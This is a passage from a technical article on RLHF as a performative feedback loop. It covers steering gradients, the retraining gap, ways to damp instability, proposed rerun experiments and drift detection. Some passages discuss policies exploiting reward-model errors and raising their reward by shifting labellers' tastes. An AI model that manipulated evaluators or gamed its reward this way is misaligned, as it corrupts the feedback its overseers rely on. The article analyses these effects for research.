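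A change in θ affects F directly and also through the next reward model. By the chain rule,

$$\frac{dF}{d\theta}=\frac{\partial J}{\partial\theta}+\frac{\partial J}{\partial\phi}\,\frac{d\phi^*}{d\theta}$$

To find how the reward model responds, use the fact that the gradient of L with respect to φ is zero at the best fit, for every θ. Differentiating that condition gives

$$\nabla^2_{\phi\phi}L\;\frac{d\phi^*}{d\theta}+\nabla^2_{\phi\theta}L=0$$

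Solving for dφ*/dθ and substituting it gives the full gradient:

$$\frac{dF}{d\theta}=\frac{\partial J}{\partial\theta}\;-\;\frac{\partial J}{\partial\phi}\left[\nabla^2_{\phi\phi}L\right]^{-1}\nabla^2_{\phi\theta}L$$

Ordinary RLHF follows only ∂J/∂θ, which treats the reward model as fixed. Gauthier and colleagues call the rest of the gradient the *parameter-steering* gradient. They show that including it is equivalent to adding a bonus to each response's score in ordinary policy training. The bonus measures how much the average score of the policy's responses would rise if the reward model learned from slightly more copies of that response.

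This game can have a better optimum because fitting the reward model can make its average error on the training data zero. This happens if the developers fit numerical scores by least squares and the model includes a freely fitted constant. The average score of the policy's responses then equals their average true worth, so the leading policy maximises true worth minus the KL penalty, which is what the developers wanted. In the P and Q example, writing P yields −1 and writing Q yields +1, so the leading policy writes Q.

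The argument depends on that constant, which comparisons can't determine, so the equality doesn't carry over directly to most RLHF. The one-parameter reward model has no constant either. If every response is worth +1, the model's average score after refitting is the square of the average of f, which is 0 for an even split and 1 for a single style. With a weak KL penalty, a policy optimized with the refit taken into account will produce only one style, even though labellers don't care which.

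Gauthier and colleagues also prove that a simplified loop without the steering term can converge to a poor policy. In their example, the response is a point in space, its true value peaks at a target, and the reward model is linear. Every policy then lies on the line through the origin in the direction of the first reward model's weights, and the loop converges to a point on this line beyond the best one. Without weight decay (a routine pull of the weights toward zero), the final reward model's score for the final response equals its true value, so refitting doesn't change the model.

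### The test on a language model

Computing the full steering term is impractical for a large reward model, because it requires inverting a matrix with a row and a column for every parameter. Gauthier and colleagues replace the matrix with the identity and estimate the effect of each response on its own score only. With numerical scores, the correction becomes

$$-\left(r_\phi(x,y)-U(x,y)\right)\,\|\nabla_\phi r_\phi(x,y)\|^2$$

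where U is the true worth. Responses that the reward model overrates lose points and those it underrates gain them. Because U is normally unknown, they also built a version that estimates the error from how the reward model's predictions changed at its last update.

They tested both versions, adapted to comparisons, on Llama-3.2-1B, a language model with about a billion parameters. In each of 500 rounds, the policy wrote eight short responses to one prompt, and the training procedure fine-tuned it on the response with the highest score, calculated with or without the correction. A frozen copy of the original Llama model served as the labelling oracle. Another language model then judged the trained policies' answers to the 817 questions of TruthfulQA, a test built around common misconceptions.

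| Compared with standard iterative RLHF | Wins | Losses | Ties | Win rate without ties |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correction using the oracle | 440 | 256 | 121 | 63.2% |
| Correction without the oracle | 242 | 201 | 374 | 54.6% |

The 63.2% could have causes other than foresight. This version used the oracle when choosing among the eight responses, whereas standard RLHF used only the reward model's scores. The oracle rated each response by its probability under the original Llama model, so correcting toward its ratings works much like a stronger penalty for drifting from the starting model. That alone might reduce false answers. A run that selected responses directly by the oracle's ratings would have helped to separate these explanations.

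The version without the oracle is the fairer test, and its advantage is small. In a one-sided test, the probability of a margin this large arising by chance is about 3%, but the test covers only variation between questions. Gauthier and colleagues trained each version with one random seed, and differences between seeds can be large. They describe the experiment as a proof of concept. It ran on a laptop in about ten hours, and only the reward model's final layer was trainable.

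The derivation also assumes that the reward model's loss is strongly convex, so that the best response is unique and the matrix is invertible. Gauthier and colleagues checked this assumption in a separate simulation with a small neural network. The loss curved downward in at least one direction at all 81 checkpoints. The simplified correction still pointed in nearly the same direction as the full-matrix correction, with an average cosine similarity of 0.956. But neither correction is guaranteed to be right without strong convexity, so their agreement doesn't show that either one is.

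### Performative reinforcement learning

A separate branch of the theory makes the policy the deployed model from the start. Mandal, Triantafyllou and Radanovic (2022), in *Performative Reinforcement Learning*, study an environment whose rewards and dynamics depend on the policy in use. Let M(π) be the environment that π causes, and let V(π′; M) be the total reward that π′ earns in environment M. Rewards further in the future count for less. Then

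$$\pi_{\mathrm{S}}\in\arg\max_{\pi'}V(\pi';M(\pi_{\mathrm{S}})),\qquad \pi_{\mathrm{O}}\in\arg\max_{\pi'}V(\pi';M(\pi'))$$

define a stable policy π_S and an optimal policy π_O. Both maximise reward, whereas performative risk measures prediction error.

Mandal and colleagues prove that repeatedly optimising a regularised version of the reward converges to a stable policy, under conditions on how the environment responds. *Performative Reinforcement Learning with Linear Markov Decision Process* (2024) extends the approach to environments with linear structure and notes that an optimal policy need not be stable. *Achieve Performatively Optimal Policy for Performative Reinforcement Learning* (2025) notes that earlier work in this branch reached only stable policies, which may be suboptimal, and seeks an algorithm that reaches the optimal one.

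For RLHF, M(π) could contain the reward model refitted to the responses of π. The optimal policy is then the leader's choice in Gauthier and colleagues' game. This version also avoids some of the trouble with D(φ), because a policy determines the distribution of its own responses regardless of how it was trained. Warm starts and optimizer settings no longer make that distribution ambiguous, though they still affect which policy training produces. If developers pool data from earlier rounds, the next reward model also depends on earlier policies, so M is no longer a function of π alone.

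If the reward in M(π) is the labellers' own judgement, a policy can earn more by changing their tastes. In the earlier example, labellers' tastes drift toward what they read, with c = 0.6. A policy that writes both styles equally often leaves them indifferent and earns 0. A policy that writes only long responses leads them to value each one at 0.6, and one that writes only short responses does equally well. No other policy earns as much, so the optimal policies by this definition are the two that shift labellers' tastes as far as they will go.

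## What the framing still clarifies

Performative prediction separates three questions about an RLHF loop: whether retraining settles, whether the reward model predicts judgements well on the responses it causes, and whether the policy is good. This is useful even if no fixed distribution map exists. A favourable answer to one question doesn't guarantee a favourable answer to the others. In the two-style cycle, retraining never settles and the reward model predicts badly, but the policy is as good as any other because labellers consider both styles equally bad. In the P and Q example, the untruthful reward model is stable and predicts perfectly, yet the policy writes only the worse style.

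### The retraining gap

Developers can measure how far a reward model is from being the best fit to the responses it caused. They train a policy against φ_t, collect judgements on its responses, and set some of these aside. Then they refit the reward model to the rest, which gives φ̂_t. The *retraining gap* is

$$G_t = L_t(\phi_t)-L_t(\hat\phi_t)$$

where L_t is the average loss on the judgements they set aside. With a fixed map and unlimited data, the gap is zero exactly when φ_t is stable. But the measurement doesn't need a map, because it concerns only the responses at hand. In the two-style loop at τ = 2, the gap is 0.55, 0.13 and 0.03 in the first three rounds. In the cycle at τ = 0.5, it stays near 3.7.

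Both losses must come from held-out data, because a large network can fit the noise in its own training labels and so look better than it is. The held-out gap can be negative if the new sample is too small to improve on the old model.

*Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Ackermann, Ishida and Sugiyama, 2025) uses the same comparison to explain over-optimisation. The reward model that best fits the SFT policy's responses generally has a higher loss on a later policy's responses than the one that best fits those later responses. Collecting more SFT data doesn't remove the difference if the reward model can't represent the labellers' preferences exactly, because the best fit then depends on which responses it has to cover.

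They also refit without new labels, weighting each old comparison by how much likelier its two responses have become under the new policy. This could give an early estimate of the gap. It assumes that prompts and labellers haven't changed, and the error bound grows in proportion to the largest weight. After 200 nats of drift, the log-ratio for a single response averages 200, so the old comparisons would be useless. Ackermann and colleagues apply the correction repeatedly during policy training and report better summarisation and chatbot policies than standard PPO produces.

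### Reading the gap with the change in predictions

The gap can be small even when the reward model and the labellers disagree strongly about rare responses. Suppose a policy writes 98% long responses, the reward model scores both styles equally, and labellers prefer short ones by one point. On a pair with one response of each style, the correct reward model lowers the expected loss by 0.11. Only 4% of pairs are mixed in this way, so the gap is about 0.004. A gap that small would need around 1,700 held-out comparisons to be twice its standard error, and Wolf and colleagues collected 1,000 per round in total. Yet if the team refits the reward model correctly and trains the policy with τ = 0.1 and the last policy as the reference, the policy goes from 98% long to 99.8% short.

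Developers should therefore also measure how much the refit changes the predicted score differences, both on the current responses and on a varied set of older ones. The slope of the Bradley–Terry loss never exceeds 1, so the gap can't be larger than the average absolute change on the same pairs, which leaves three combinations of large or small gap and large or small change.

| Gap | Change in predictions | Likely explanation |
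|---|---|---|
| Large | Large | The reward model was wrong about responses it caused |
| Small | Large | The new data hardly constrain the change, which may come from the seed or from a few rare responses |
| Small | Small | The reward model is close to a resting point |

Refitting twice on the same data with different seeds shows how large a change can come from chance alone. Whether a change counts as small also depends on τ.

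### Why a small gap doesn't show a good policy

The gap subtracts the loss of the refitted model, so any error the two models share cancels out, such as a lie that labellers approve of or a style that both models misjudge but the policy never writes. Gauthier and colleagues argue that retraining on a policy's exploitative responses can even reinforce the errors those responses exploit, especially if the reward model is too simple to represent what labellers value.

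Good prediction doesn't guarantee good teaching either. In *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025) took a scoring model as the ground truth and compressed its scores without changing their order. The resulting reward model ranked every pair correctly, but a 2.8-billion-parameter policy trained on it improved more slowly than policies trained on reward models that ranked about two thirds of the policy's response pairs correctly. Policy-gradient training is slow when the policy's typical responses all get similar scores. The two-style policy slowed down for the same reason once it had almost stopped writing short responses.

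Policy quality needs its own test. Labellers could compare the new policy's responses with the SFT policy's on a fixed set of prompts. This would expose the problem in the P and Q example as long as the SFT policy still writes some Q, but it wouldn't catch errors that labellers can't see.

### Three ways to damp the loop

The theory also predicts how some design choices affect stability. Suppose one full round of the loop multiplies a small deviation from a resting point by s. The loop settles if s is between −1 and 1, overshoots by more each round if s is below −1, and moves further away in one direction if s is above 1.

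A larger KL coefficient reduces the size of s if the reference policy and reward scale stay fixed and training runs long enough for the penalty to matter. If the reference is the previous policy, a larger coefficient can reduce overshoot but can't stop a runaway. In the loop where labellers' tastes follow what they read, s becomes 1 + c/τ, which is above 1 for every τ.

Smaller policy updates have a similar limitation. If each warm-started round covers only a fraction k of the usual change, the multiplier becomes

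$$1-k+ks$$

Smaller updates can stop an overshoot, as in the warm-started two-style loop, but if s is above 1, the multiplier stays above 1 and the loop still runs away, though more slowly. When the loop has many parameters, the eigenvalues of a matrix replace s, and small enough updates stabilize the loop if every eigenvalue has a real part below 1. If developers reset the policy each round and keep the reference fixed, the multiplier is roughly ks, so smaller updates can also stop a runaway.

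Refitting on all past data damps changes in the reward model because each new batch is a smaller share of the total. The old judgements must still be valid, or pooling them will tie the reward model to preferences that labellers no longer hold. The theoretical guarantee also requires a convex loss, and it doesn't rule out swings in the policy when τ is very small.

Only pooling has direct experimental support in repeated RLHF. Wolf and colleagues found that it gave the best results as early as the second round. But by the fourth round, the pooled reward model had four times as much data as one trained on the newest batch alone. When they sampled from all rounds but kept the total amount of data constant, the advantage over using only the newest batch was slight. Much of the benefit may have come from the amount of data rather than damping. They kept the KL coefficient and the number of policy-training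 steps constant, so these experiments don't test the other two predictions.

### A response that developers can rerun

Developers can rerun policy training, whereas a bank has to deploy a model and wait for borrowers to respond. Kehrenberg and colleagues argue that repeated retraining seems practical only where an institution can cheaply simulate the response. They know of no study that recorded a distribution map from real deployments, and doing so would be costly and sometimes unethical.

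Developers can observe a policy's actual response to a different reward model, rather than simulate it, by rerunning training. They can restore a saved policy and its optimizer state, train it against the other reward model, and compare the results. They can do this without showing either policy to users, and they don't need new labels to compare the policies' outputs.

Kehrenberg and colleagues' other objections to recording a map still apply. Reruns reveal D(φ) only for the reward models that developers try, and changing the architecture can make the recorded results obsolete. But developers don't need the whole map to find out whether φ is the main influence on the data.

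### The rerun experiment

A suitable test would train 27 policies, one for each combination of three reward models, three training histories and three seeds. The reward models should come from successive rounds of the same loop, because nearly identical models would make the seeds look dominant, while models with unrelated aims would make the reward model look dominant. The three histories could be the SFT policy and the saved states from two earlier rounds, with each saved state including the KL reference and the optimizer's averages. Prompts, settings and the number of steps would stay the same.

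Each policy then answers the same held-out prompts, and the team measures traits that labellers react to, such as length, flattery and admission of mistakes. For one trait, let m be the policy's average:

$$m_{ijk}=\mu+R_i+H_j+I_{ij}+e_{ijk}$$

Here μ is the overall average, R_i the effect of reward model i, H_j the effect of history j, and e_ijk the variation between seeds. The interaction I_ij is large if a reward model's effect depends on the policy's history.

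If R accounts for most of the variation across the important traits, a fixed map is a fair approximation for histories like those in the test. If H or I is large, the map needs the inherited state as an argument. If e is large, developers can at best obtain the map averaged over seeds. Even a dominant R doesn't guarantee stability, because the response to the reward model may be too steep. Dividing the change in responses by the change in scores roughly measures this steepness.

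Small models would need only modest compute. Wolf and colleagues took 35 hours to run four rounds on one A100 graphics processor, and at that rate 27 runs would take roughly 240 hours. This is probably an overestimate, since their rounds also included collecting data and training a reward model. Larger policies would need far more compute.

Twenty-seven runs can identify only large effects. With only three reward models, the 95% confidence interval for the spread between them runs from about half the estimate to six times the estimate, if the effects are roughly normally distributed. *What Broke & Why* calculates that with a standard deviation of 5 percentage points between seeds, detecting a 5-point gain takes 16 seeds and detecting a 2-point gain takes about 99. By the same formula, nine runs per reward model could at best detect a difference of about 6.6 points. For a trait as variable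 as the admission rate in Feng and colleagues' experiments, the smallest detectable difference would be about 25 points.

### The closest published experiments

No published experiment appears to have varied the reward model, training history and seed together in an RLHF loop. The closest is by Razin and colleagues, who trained several initial policies against four public reward models, with three runs for each combination, and found that the best reward model differed between policies. This is evidence that a reward model's effect depends on the starting policy. But the starting policies were mostly different language models rather than one model with different histories, and the study mainly measured reward, not how far the responses moved.

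Experiments that varied only the reward and the seed have produced different results about which matters more. In *Why2Speak*, the measured dependence of decisions on written reasoning averaged 0.03 under a reward for accuracy and 0.08 under one that also rewarded this dependence. That difference is much smaller than the spread among the three accuracy runs. *Correctness vs Efficiency* varied the set of tests used to reward a program. The reward affected whether programs failed by giving wrong answers or by exceeding resource limits much more than the seed did. But overall accuracy was almost the same under different rewards, at 61.7% and 61.6% for two of the 32-billion-parameter versions. Whether the reward or the seed matters more can therefore depend on the trait being measured, even within one experiment.

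*When LLM Reward Design Fails* (2026) offers a template for the analysis, though it concerns agents in simulated tasks, not RLHF. It varied the reward function with the training seed fixed, then the seed with the reward function fixed. In simple grid worlds, the reward function accounted for most of the variation, while in another group of tasks the seed usually did. Some of the estimated shares exceeded 100%, which can happen when each estimate fixes the other factor at one arbitrary value. Trying every combination of reward function and seed avoids this, but even then the confidence intervals were wide.

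### Detecting drift that the model causes

Rerunning policy training can't show how people react. A growing retraining gap could also come from new prompts or changes in the labellers that the policy didn't cause. *When Predictions Shape Reality* (2026) distinguishes *covariate shift*, in which the inputs change but their relationship to the outcomes doesn't, from *concept shift*, in which that relationship changes. In RLHF, new kinds of prompts and responses are covariate shift, and labellers judging the same responses differently is concept shift. Either shift can have outside causes, such as an ageing population.

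The remedy for drift depends on its cause. *Performative Drift Resistant Classification Using Generative Domain Adversarial Networks* (2025) argues that retraining may be ineffective against drift that the model causes, because each update can produce more drift.

*Identifying Predictions That Influence the Future* (Gower-Winter, Krempl and colleagues, 2024) presents a test for drift of this kind. The test replaces some or all of the model's predictions with an arbitrary pattern that gives every data point in a region the same label, then swaps the labels at fixed intervals. If the amount of data in a region rises and falls with its assigned label, the predictions are probably causing the change. Longer intervals made real effects easier to detect, and keeping more of the model's ordinary predictions made detection harder. The test raised false alarms in up to 20% of runs in some settings,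 despite a 1% significance threshold. The evidence comes from synthetic data and from real datasets with artificial feedback added.

No published detector of this kind appears to exist for RLHF, but the same principle applies. Developers could randomly assign users to one of two policies for several weeks, then give both groups the same policy and compare what they ask for. They could also have both groups judge the same fixed set of responses. Lasting differences in the requests would be covariate shift caused by the policy, and differences in the judgements would be concept shift. The same experiment with labellers instead of users could estimate how strongly what people read affects their tastes. The comparison would miss changes that spread from one group to the other, for example through shared advice on writing prompts.
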